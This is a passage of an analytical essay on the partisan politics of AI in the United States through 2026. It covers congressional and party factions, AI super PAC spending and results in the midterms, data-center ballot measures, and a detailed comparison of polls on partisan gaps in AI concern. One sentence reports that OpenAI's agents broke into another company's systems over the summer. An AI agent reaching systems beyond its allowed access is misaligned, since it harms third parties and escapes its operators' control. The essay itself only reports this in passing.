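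Congress was also cooperating in 2024, when a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. By June 2026 the parties were divided, according to *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, for which the news organization NOTUS classified 256 members by their bills and public statements. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and fewer than 15% were critical. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% were positive. Excluding members with mixed views, about four in five in each party held their party's more common view.

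But these labels cover several different opinions. NOTUS usually counted a member who sponsored a bill to protect state AI laws as critical of AI, whatever the member thought of the technology. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members separately on five subjects, from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but far apart on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

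The two counts are hard to reconcile on regulation, since members of both parties told NOTUS that Democrats wanted more of it. But neither count shows a partisan split over whether people could lose control of AI, a possibility few members discuss. *What Washington Says About AGI* found only about 20 members of Congress who took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

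### Republicans: the White House against populists and states

The White House and its allies among technology investors want American companies to build AI quickly under one light national standard. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's main AI adviser, warned that a reversal of investment in AI could cause a recession (Weigel 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Trump wrote in August 2026 that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor."

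Many Republicans in Congress agree. Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS that the less the government was involved, the better. This camp mentions losing to China more than any other danger, and Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "a China issue."

Republican critics mostly worry about other dangers, including lost jobs, chatbots that harm teenagers, and data centers that raise electricity bills. The Daily Herald names Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri among the critics who think rapid AI growth could hurt the party's appeal to ordinary workers.

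Republican state officials have clashed with the White House over AI. DeSantis tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights." In Utah, the administration told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed a bill that would require AI companies to disclose more about safety. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who introduced the bill, complained to Politico about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from dealing with their own problems.

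Some populists object more to Trump's AI advisers than to AI itself. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's policy was unpopular because his main adviser represented Big Tech. Humans First, a group led by the longtime Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, protests against data centers while professing loyalty to Trump. The group may have little influence. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), people familiar with the administration said it had no access to the White House, and some conservative outlets have disowned it.

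A few prominent Republicans do fear loss of control. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems for federal testing, including tests for loss of control. A month later, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Some Republicans outside the populist camp share this fear. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for much AI legislation, said in October 2026 that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

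### Democrats: how much to restrict

On the Democratic side, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the party, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have made the most aggressive proposal. Their AI Data Center Moratorium Act would pause construction of new AI data centers nationwide until stronger safeguards are in place, according to Townhall (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing AI companies and data centers. Representatives Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs have a tax plan to protect workers from mass layoffs.

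Sanders is unusual in combining several fears about AI. He talks mostly about jobs and billionaires, and in a November 2025 video he said that AI was not inherently bad and that the question was who controlled it. But *What Washington Says About AGI* also lists him among the members of Congress who take both AGI and its dangers seriously. Someone who hears only that Sanders opposes data centers could easily miss his concern about AGI.

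Democrats who are friendlier to business want to attach conditions to AI's growth. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, say these Democrats prefer community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises benefits to local residents, to a ban on data centers. They would control the pace of advanced AI development rather than prohibit it. Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro welcomed Amazon's plan in June 2025 to spend at least $20 billion on data centers in his state. California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later.

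The Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology industry group, published a report by Dave Vorland, a former Biden official, arguing that the Democratic Party's attacks on technology companies cost it working-class voters and young men. The report cites a November 2025 poll by the Democratic pollster David Shor, in which the seven largest technology companies had an average net favorability of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category had −2. Voters evidently like many of the companies that politicians attack. But the poll doesn't show that those attacks changed anyone's vote, and the group's corporate partners have an interest in the report's conclusion.

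Irwin and colleagues describe two further Democratic camps. One wants to begin with popular measures, such as federal versions of the disclosure rules in California and New York. The other has adopted the AI safety lobby's demands, including independent audits of advanced models and limits on chip exports.

| Camp | Main fears | Main demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House and investors | China taking the lead, state rules slowing AI | One light national standard, more data centers |
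| Republican populists and state officials | Lost jobs, harm to children, electricity bills | Freedom for states to regulate, liability for AI companies |
| Progressive Democrats | Lost jobs, concentrated wealth, the cost of data centers | A pause on data centers, taxes on AI companies |
| Business-friendly Democrats | Lost investment, voters who like technology | Conditions on data centers, moderate rules |
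| Safety-minded Democrats | Catastrophic accidents or misuse | Independent audits, limits on chip exports |

Democrats from different camps can end up on the same side, as they did in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist, ordered the first statewide pause on data centers, for one year. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, had wanted a three-year pause. Voters who followed their disagreement over the length learned that both wanted a pause.

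Many Democrats are also wary of sounding hostile to AI. When NOTUS asked members whether it had classified them correctly, so many Democratic offices objected that it moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed." One of them was Dave Min of California, who had earlier said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if politicians didn't prepare for AI. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to a more positive label. Without the objections, about 68% of Democrats would have counted as critical, which is almost the same as the share of Republicans who counted as positive.

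### Saunders's map of four factions

In May 2026, Saunders, the political scientist who expects voters to sort on AI from the bottom up, mapped these factions using two crossing lines. One separates Democrats from Republicans, and the other separates people who favor AI from people who oppose it. He thinks the line between the parties once divided voters mostly by economics but has rotated since 1960, so that education now best predicts a voter's side.

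| Party | Against AI | For AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | Bernie Sanders, Warren, former antitrust official Lina Khan, labor unions | Newsom, Representative Ritchie Torres, investor Reid Hoffman, Alex Bores |
| Republicans | Hawley, Bannon, Blackburn, commentator Tucker Carlson | Vance, Sacks, Musk, investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel |

The map explains why politicians from opposite parties can sound alike. Hawley and Khan both attack the power of technology companies, but Saunders points out that they want different remedies. Khan tried to block mergers, while Hawley wants to change the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. The wings of the two parties that are critical of technology companies may therefore find it easier to defeat a bill together than to agree on one.

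The map also suggests why Republican supporters of AI have had more influence than Democratic ones. Republican supporters reach the president directly through donors and advisers, so they can make policy even when they disagree on details. Democratic supporters were out of power and had to persuade their own party first.

The map's least convincing placement is that of Bores, a New York state assemblyman. It puts him beside Hoffman and opposite Warren, which implies that he is on the industry's side. His bill to pay an "AI dividend" does suggest that he wants AI to succeed and its gains to be shared. But he also co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the industry's biggest campaign group chose him as its first target because of that act.

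Newsom is nearly as hard to place, since he vetoed one safety bill and signed another. Blackburn appears among AI's opponents because of her work on child safety, yet by 2026 she was also proposing to override state AI laws. Musk appears among its supporters, though he later backed a slowdown. Some of these people changed their positions, but they are hard to place mainly because "for AI" and "against AI" combine several questions. Someone can find AI useful, want strict rules for its developers and oppose a data center near their home.

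*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes six groups: the "Tech Right," AI safety, AI ethics, AI populists, MAGA populists and pragmatists. It separates people who worry about a catastrophe from populists, who mainly object to the companies that control AI. This distinction helps predict opinion on AI risk, because a successful populist campaign could make voters angrier at AI companies without making them more afraid of losing control of AI.

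Saunders invites corrections to his placements on the map. The map leaves out ordinary voters, so it can show which messages they might hear but not how they divide over AI.

### Republican voters amid the argument

Trump voters have not united behind the president's position on AI. In Politico's May 2026 poll, only 13% of them wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies. They were evenly divided on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, with 42% on each side.

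Trump voters who identified with MAGA were closer to his position on AI than his other voters were. Among MAGA voters, 55% thought the administration had done enough to keep the United States ahead in AI, compared with 43% of his other voters. MAGA voters were also less likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (42% compared with 51%). These differences could reflect general confidence in Trump as well as anything he said about AI. A Fox News poll reported by Balara found a smaller gap on a simpler question, with 57% of MAGA Republicans and 53% of all Republicans viewing AI favorably.

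Surveys by groups that want more regulation show more Republican support for it. In Toscano and Stone's survey, for example, Trump voters strongly favored Republicans who would hold AI companies liable for harm to children. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that 71% of voters nationwide in the same survey had a negative view of how AI would affect society.

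Some of the institute's questions favored its own side. Respondents agreed more with Pope Leo XIV that AI must serve the human good, and with Hawley that AI is a threat, than with Andreessen that it may be one of the best things people have ever produced. Almost anyone, probably including Andreessen, can accept the pope's statement. A fairer comparison would have used the industry's more popular argument, that slowing down helps China.

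ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) has a similar weakness. ARI, which lobbies for AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters whether the government should be able to delay a new AI system if national security experts found that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat. About 81% said yes. The question assumes that the experts have already established the danger, which people would dispute in practice. Still, the result shows that most Republicans accept government control of a dangerous AI system in principle, whatever they think of regulation in general.

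Polls seem to conflict on federal preemption of state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies found that Trump voters in Republican states opposed it, but Politico found that 59% of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, while 24% wanted to leave them to the states. Both findings can be right, because a voter may want a national law and still object to blocking state laws before there is one. The national and state samples may also differ.

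Comparable polls of the Democratic factions are harder to find, but Politico's poll suggests that Democratic voters hadn't adopted their leaders' defense of state laws either. Only 27% of Kamala Harris voters wanted to leave AI rules to the states, while 51% preferred the federal government. Harris and Trump voters differed by 3 points on that answer.

### The money in the 2026 campaign

Four groups account for most of the campaign spending on AI. AI-focused super PACs spent a total of $72.3 million, according to Gage. Groups that opposed strict regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that wanted more safeguards spent $44.4 million.

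| Group | Main backers | Strategy | General election results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Help candidates in both parties who favor light national rules | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Help candidates in both parties who favor safeguards | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
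| Tomorrow Together | Democratic strategists and donors | Attack allies of the AI industry | All six targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and unions of teachers and professors | Make the industry's money a liability | All five targets lost |

The largest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get an opponent of regulation. Democratic voters in the district heard the same general message on AI from both leading candidates.

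After the primaries, the industry became more cautious. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where winning reveals little about voters' views. White (2026) found the same pattern in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group whose methods Leading the Future copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

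Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, more than it spent on any other general election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Candidates the group backed also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

The populist groups' apparently perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. Their eleven victories involved ten candidates, because Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance both targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in that election. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

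Public First supported candidates of both parties because they favored AI safeguards, so its results help separate the effect of that position from the effect of party. It backed four winning Democrats, including Scott Wiener, who wrote both of the California safety bills that reached Newsom. Four of its Republicans lost, and the main exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Those Republicans should have done better if support for AI safeguards had been decisive, so their party seems to have mattered much more.

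### Data centers and the Democratic victory

Democrats advertised much more against data centers than the AI groups did on safety. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, almost twice what all the AI-focused super PACs spent. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races for Congress and governor.

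These advertisements were mostly about money. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown said Husted had given away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop data centers from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to consumers, but it failed, and Brown won. An Ohio Democrat could learn from this campaign that the party opposed data center subsidies without learning what it thought about the danger of advanced AI.

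Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on the same day, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry lost 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures banned data centers, and others paused construction or limited tax breaks. Ballot measures don't carry party labels. Many Republicans presumably supported these, since a May Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. Trump's support for data centers was one of his clearest positions on AI, but voters in Republican-leaning states still sided against the industry.

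AI's contribution to the Democratic victory is harder to measure. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In the mid-2026 poll, 6% put AI among their top two issues, but the exit poll asked about AI directly and included data centers. A voter angry about an electricity bill could call them a major factor without thinking about AI models.

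Newsweek noted on the morning after the election that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost were AI boosters, but most House Republicans probably were boosters. NOTUS found that roughly 70% were positive about AI. If the same share were boosters, 13 or more of 15 losers would be boosters about one time in eight by chance alone. The comparison also doesn't account for how competitive each member's district was.

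Analysts mostly avoided calling AI decisive. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI hadn't decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Both accounts are compatible with AI reinforcing complaints about prices and corruption that were already hurting Republicans.

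The Democrats' landslide in the midterms, which Saunders had named as a test, weakens Vorland's argument that attacking technology companies loses the party votes. The attacks may still have driven away some voters, but not enough to prevent the landslide. Anyone hoping to move the party toward the Chamber of Progress will find it harder to argue that attacking the companies loses elections.

The disagreement is moving to what Democrats should do with their majorities. Representative Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. Hashim thinks Congress could pass a stronger bill than the one Trahan negotiated with Republicans, perhaps requiring approval for the most powerful models. But Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split, partly because its new members won on very different platforms,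 and one Democratic insider told them that "there is no plan."

### Which party's message is clearer

By the end of 2026, the Democratic message was clearer than the Republican one, mainly because most Democratic disputes were about how far to restrict AI companies. Sanders wants to stop data centers and business-friendly Democrats want to allow them with conditions, but both tell voters that the industry needs limits. Republican leaders disagree about whether to restrict AI companies at all. Trump's administration tried to stop Utah from regulating AI, while DeSantis and Huckabee Sanders wanted their states to be free to regulate it.

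The best evidence against this judgment is NOTUS's count, in which Republicans in Congress were at least as united as Democrats. But few voters know where their representative stands on AI. They are more likely to hear from Trump, a governor or a well-known commentator such as Bannon, and these Republicans contradict each other. The count also predates much of the Democratic advertising and Trump's September agreement with the AI companies.

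The Democratic Party's position is clearest on data centers, fairly clear on state AI laws and much less clear on loss of control, which featured little in its advertising. Under the divided-party prediction, Democratic voters should therefore account for most of any new partisan gap, which should appear on data centers and regulation before fear of extinction. The gap on data centers may not be wide, though, because so many Republican voters already oppose them.

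## What polls show about the partisan gap, 2023 to 2026

The best test of whether Democrats account for most of any new partisan gap is a question that the same pollster has asked more than once. Any change in the gap can then be divided between the parties:

change in the gap = change among Democrats − change among Republicans

Suppose the share of Democrats who fear AI rises by 10 points while the Republican share stays the same. The gap grows by 10 points, as the divided-party model predicts. It also grows by 10 points if the Democratic share rises by 20 and the Republican share by 10, but then both parties are becoming more fearful. Researchers couldn't tell which had happened from a single poll taken afterwards.

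### Starting points in 2023

In 2023, Republicans were at least as likely as Democrats to think AI might threaten humanity, but they were more likely to worry that regulation would go too far. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, found a similar pattern in an online poll of 2,444 adults that April. Democrats were more in favor of regulating AI, which the poll compared to how the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but political identity made no difference to support for pausing some kinds of AI research.

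Republicans may have objected to a new regulator because the parties have argued about federal agencies for decades, whereas hardly anyone had a partisan opinion about pausing research. Being less worried about AI doesn't fully explain their objection, since a pause is arguably the more drastic policy.

The poll took place six months before President Biden's executive order, when voters had heard very little from either party about AI. At least part of the later gap on regulation therefore existed before the party cues that might seem to explain it.

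### Pew's question about concern and excitement

Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats until June 2025, when about 50% of each party said they were more concerned than excited. Falling concern among Republicans accounted for nearly two thirds of the 14-point change in the gap between 2023 and 2025.

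That doesn't fit the prediction that most of the change would come from Democrats. However, few party leaders said much about AI in those years, and the presidency changed hands midway through, so cues about AI may explain little of the change.

Pew's question also makes people weigh concern against excitement, so its result can change even if nobody becomes less afraid. The *2025 National AI Poll* (2025), from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, measured the two feelings separately in February 2025. It found that 46% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were nervous or very afraid, but 14% of Republicans and only 5% of Democrats were excited about AI. Some of the Republican change in Pew's series could therefore reflect growing enthusiasm rather than declining fear.

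### When the parties crossed over

Pew's surveys are too far apart to show when Democrats became the more negative party. Jones surveyed Americans online every day from April 2024 to May 2026 and found that support for AI declined over the period. Democrats were initially more supportive than Republicans, but became the less supportive party in December 2024, the month after Trump won the presidential election.

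The date of the crossover is imprecise because the monthly samples are small. Jones had 8,551 respondents in all, or about 330 a month. If a third of them belonged to each party, the margin of error on the gap in any one month would be about 13 points. The parties must be close together around a crossover, so random variation can easily move the apparent date by a few months. The series is good evidence that the parties changed places around the time of the election, but it isn't precise enough to establish whether this happened just before or just after.

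An online sample may also overstate support for AI, because people who answer surveys online probably use AI more than people who don't. YouGov (2025) found in June that 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all adults. If the overstatement is about the same in both parties, it affects the level of support more than the gap between them.

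Opinion of AI also worsened in other polls. In the same YouGov series, the share of adults who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It then leveled off, at 46% in YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2. In that survey, the share was 51% among Democrats and 41% among Republicans.

### Whether AI will end the human race

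YouGov has also repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found 46% very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, and a November poll found 43%. The national figure was 37% in March 2025, 43% that June and 45% in the spring 2026 survey, about the same as three years earlier.

Liberals' views changed in a way that the averages don't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with those from September 2026.

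| Group | Concerned in 2023 | Concerned in September 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | −3 | +17 | +20 |

Liberals accounted for 19 points of the 20-point change in the gap. If each poll included about 300 people from each group, the margin of error on that change would be around 11 points, so the change is probably real. It closely resembles what the divided-party formula predicts.

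The gap between the parties can be smaller than the gap between liberals and conservatives, because many Democrats and some Republicans call themselves moderate. If liberals make up 60% of Democrats, conservatives make up 75% of Republicans, and half of everyone else in both parties is concerned, then about 57% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans are concerned. The partisan gap is then 11 points, compared with 17 between liberals and conservatives.

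The spring 2026 survey reported this question by party, and the difference was small.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very concerned | 21% | 15% | 18% |
| Somewhat concerned | 31% | 23% | 30% |
| Not very or not at all concerned | 36% | 40% | 35% |
| Not sure | 12% | 22% | 17% |

In total, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned. This 4-point gap may reflect a difference in willingness to answer, because among people who gave an opinion, 59% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were concerned. Independents were less concerned than either party, at 38%.

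Two things could explain why the partisan gap was small in spring but the ideological gap was large in September. Liberals may have become much more worried over the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and warnings about AI became more prominent. Or the ideological gap may already have been large in spring, with the partisan gap smaller because both parties include moderates. The spring survey included 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, so the margin of error on its partisan gap was about 10 points after weighting. A partisan gap of 11 points in September would be compatible with no change since spring.

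### The same questions a year apart

Quinnipiac University's polls give the best direct comparison of the parties during Trump's second term. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,562 adults by telephone in April 2025. Eleven months later, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults many of the same questions. The last row of the table covers only people with jobs.

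| Answer | Democrats, 2025 to 2026 | Republicans, 2025 to 2026 | Partisan gap, 2025 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 50% to 59% | 46% to 52% | +4 to +7 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 60% to 70% | 53% to 61% | +7 to +9 |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 65% to 78% | 51% to 61% | +14 to +17 |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 83% to 88% | 57% to 59% | +26 to +29 |
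| Businesses aren't open enough about their use of AI | 81% to 84% | 69% to 67% | +12 to +17 |
| The people leading AI development don't represent my interests | 37% to 54% | 29% to 35% | +8 to +19 |
| I can hardly ever trust information from AI | 20% to 28% | 29% to 29% | −9 to −1 |
| I'm concerned that AI may make my job obsolete | 31% to 24% | 16% to 26% | +15 to −2 |

Democrats and Republicans both became more pessimistic about AI's effect on daily life, education and jobs. On jobs, the share of pessimists rose by 13 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, so the gap widened by only 3. Any cues from party leaders evidently had less effect than whatever made both groups more worried.

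In each of the first seven rows, Democrats became more negative relative to Republicans, by an average of 5 points. With about 400 people from each party in each poll, the margin of error on each change would be at least 10 points. The consistent direction is some evidence of a real shift, but weaker evidence than seven separate polls would provide, because the same people answered all the questions. A sample that happened to include unusually gloomy Democrats would affect every row.

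The largest of these seven changes was in opinions about the people leading AI development. Democrats became much more likely to say that these people don't represent their interests, while Republicans changed less. This view could strengthen without anyone becoming more afraid of the technology.

Concern about one's own job moved in the opposite direction. Democratic workers became less concerned and Republican workers became more concerned, which erased a 15-point gap. The number of workers from each party was small, but chance would not usually produce a 17-point change. The change suggests that people don't simply apply their party's general view of AI to their own lives. In 2026, 78% of Democrats expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 24% of Democratic workers were worried about their own jobs.

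The 2026 poll also measured how concerned people were about AI in general. Most Democrats (89%) and most Republicans (78%) were at least somewhat concerned, a gap of 11 points. The gap was larger, at 21 points, when only the very concerned were counted (49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans).

Clearer Thinking, an organization that runs online psychology studies, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on people's overall concern about AI across 16 possible problems. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, the subjects that made state AI bills partisan. An average over many problems can miss a gap on only a few of them. Only being a woman and being spiritual noticeably predicted concern, and both effects were modest.

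### How fast AI is developing

A large partisan gap on the pace of AI development appeared in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly in the United States. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, about two weeks after Trump rejected a slowdown.

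YouGov had found a much smaller gap on this subject at the beginning of June.

| Poll | Democrats who said too quickly | Republicans who said too quickly | Partisan gap | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, May 29 to June 1 | 71% | 66% | +5 | 65% |
| AP-NORC, September 24 to 28 | 76% | 54% | +22 | 64% |

If we could treat these polls as a series, they would show the partisan gap growing by 17 points in four months, with a change in Republican opinion accounting for 12 of those points. That would be the clearest sign so far of Republicans following Trump. It would also contradict the prediction that Republican opinion will stay about the same while the party's leaders disagree.

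However, the polls came from different organizations. YouGov samples people who volunteer to take surveys online, while AP-NORC uses a randomly recruited panel. They may also have worded the question or assigned people to parties differently. A 17-point difference is probably too large for sampling error alone, and the similar national totals suggest that people understood the questions similarly. I would be surprised if none of the change was real, but its size is very uncertain.

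Other polls show a gap in the same direction. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters thought the country's use of AI was moving too fast, and that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think so. Still, a majority of Republicans gave that answer in both polls in the table, so Trump's rejection of a slowdown had at most reduced that majority.

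The question doesn't measure support for a slowdown either, since someone can think AI is developing too fast and still put the race with China first. The September poll in Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked what AI companies should do. Among all adults, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

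### How serious the risks are, and what government should do about them

Democrats and Republicans also differed by 24 points in September on whether the risks of AI are very serious. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said they were.

Trump had dismissed warnings about AI less than a week before that survey began, so the September gap could be an effect of his cue. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, which included a question about general concern, the share who were very concerned was already 21 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. The two polls' questions differ, and neither poll shows what the September gap would have been without Trump's remarks.

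"The risks of AI" could also mean lost jobs, surveillance, higher electricity bills or human extinction. In spring, the partisan gap in the share of people who were very concerned was 3 points for extinction and 17 points for AI replacing human jobs. A Democrat and a Republican who fear extinction equally could therefore give different answers about how serious AI's risks are overall.

In a separate question, AP-NORC asked what the government should prioritize. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, protect American workers and promote innovation. They disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

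Older party disputes over the environment and foreign policy explain this pattern better than disagreement about AI itself. The agreement on innovation also suggests that Democrats have not simply turned against AI.

### Regulation and safety standards

Polls taken within about six weeks of each other in early 2026 found partisan gaps of very different sizes on regulation.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
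| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg, February to March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| Quinnipiac, March | Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | +29 |
| YouGov, March to April | AI should be more regulated | 83% | 77% | +6 |
| YouGov, March to April | Support the federal government blocking state AI laws | 21% | 43% | −22 |

Annenberg and Quinnipiac both asked people to judge what the government had done, whereas YouGov's question about more regulation didn't mention the government. A Republican who wants strict rules may be reluctant to criticize a government led by Trump. YouGov's 6-point gap is therefore probably a better measure of whether the parties want different amounts of regulation. The gap is slightly wider, at 9 points, in the share who wanted AI to be "much more" regulated.

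The wording seems a better explanation than the choice of pollster. Quinnipiac and YouGov found partisan gaps of 17 and 16 points when they asked nearly the same question about whether AI would reduce the number of jobs. If YouGov's sample generally made the parties look similar, it should have done so on the jobs question too.

The same distinction explains an apparent disagreement between two polls from April 2025. A national University of Massachusetts poll found that Democrats and Republicans agreed on regulating AI, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Quinnipiac found a 26-point partisan gap on whether the government was doing enough. Both results can be right, because a majority of each party can support regulation even if one majority is much larger.

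The gap on federal preemption of state laws is larger. It is also harder to attribute to party loyalty alone, because YouGov's question didn't mention Trump. About 61% of Republicans who had an opinion supported preemption, but 30% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans weren't sure. YouGov's survey also doesn't show whether the gap had grown since Trump made preemption his policy.

Support for safety standards crosses party lines. In September, Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. If Republicans are about 30% of adults, about 53% of them would have supported the standards even if the other 14% of adults were all Republicans. The true share is almost certainly higher, because that 14% must have included some independents or Democrats.

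By the same reasoning, at least 70% of Republicans must have considered AI guardrails important, since 91% of all adults did. These calculations give only the lowest possible level of Republican support, so they can't show whether there was a partisan gap of, say, 10 or 20 points.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences in a June poll "negligible." Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. By margins that held across parties, they also said developers should build the most powerful AI systems only if people can shut them down and keep control of them. The institute campaigns for such standards and chose the alternatives, so the poll is weaker evidence than Quinnipiac's.

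The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that another of the institute's polls did find a gap. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. The 12-point difference matters a lot to someone looking for early signs of sorting, though it hardly matters to a legislator who wants to know if a bill would be popular in both parties.

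Republicans and Democrats can agree almost equally on questions about specific, familiar harms. CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, found that 83% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats would require clear labels on deepfakes shared publicly. Overall support had barely changed since 2024.

In YouGov's June poll, 64% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed building data centers nearby. That 12-point gap is smaller than one would guess from the parties' campaigns that fall.

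### Why these polls don't form a single trend

Comparing results from different polls on regulation can suggest a misleading trend. The partisan gap was 29 points in Quinnipiac's poll of March 23, 2026, and 6 points in YouGov's poll of April 2. Read as a trend, these results would show the gap shrinking by 23 points in ten days. If the polls had come in the opposite order, the gap would appear to have grown by the same amount.

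Fear of extinction has the same problem. YouGov found in spring that 45% of adults were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race," while Quinnipiac found in September that 73% were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival." Real events may have raised the figure in between, but at least three other differences also matter:

- Quinnipiac asked only about a possible threat.
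- Its interviewers spoke to people by telephone, while YouGov's respondents filled in a form on a website.
- Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, compared with 18% who told YouGov they weren't sure.

Leaving out people without an opinion roughly corrects for the last difference. The figures become 54% and 74%, which are 20 points apart instead of 28. No similar calculation can remove the effects of the wording or of speaking to an interviewer.

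Even one pollster's questions can produce inconsistent results. YouGov also asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned. But when it asked about AI in spring, 48% of Republicans were concerned, even though anyone concerned that AI will end humanity should also be concerned that some technology will. Naming AI probably brings particular stories to mind, while the general question may remind people of technologies they trust.

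Some of these polls covered all adults, some only citizens, and some only registered voters, who tend to pay more attention to politics. If Zaller is right that the most politically aware people divide by party first, polls of registered voters could show a partisan gap before polls of all adults do.

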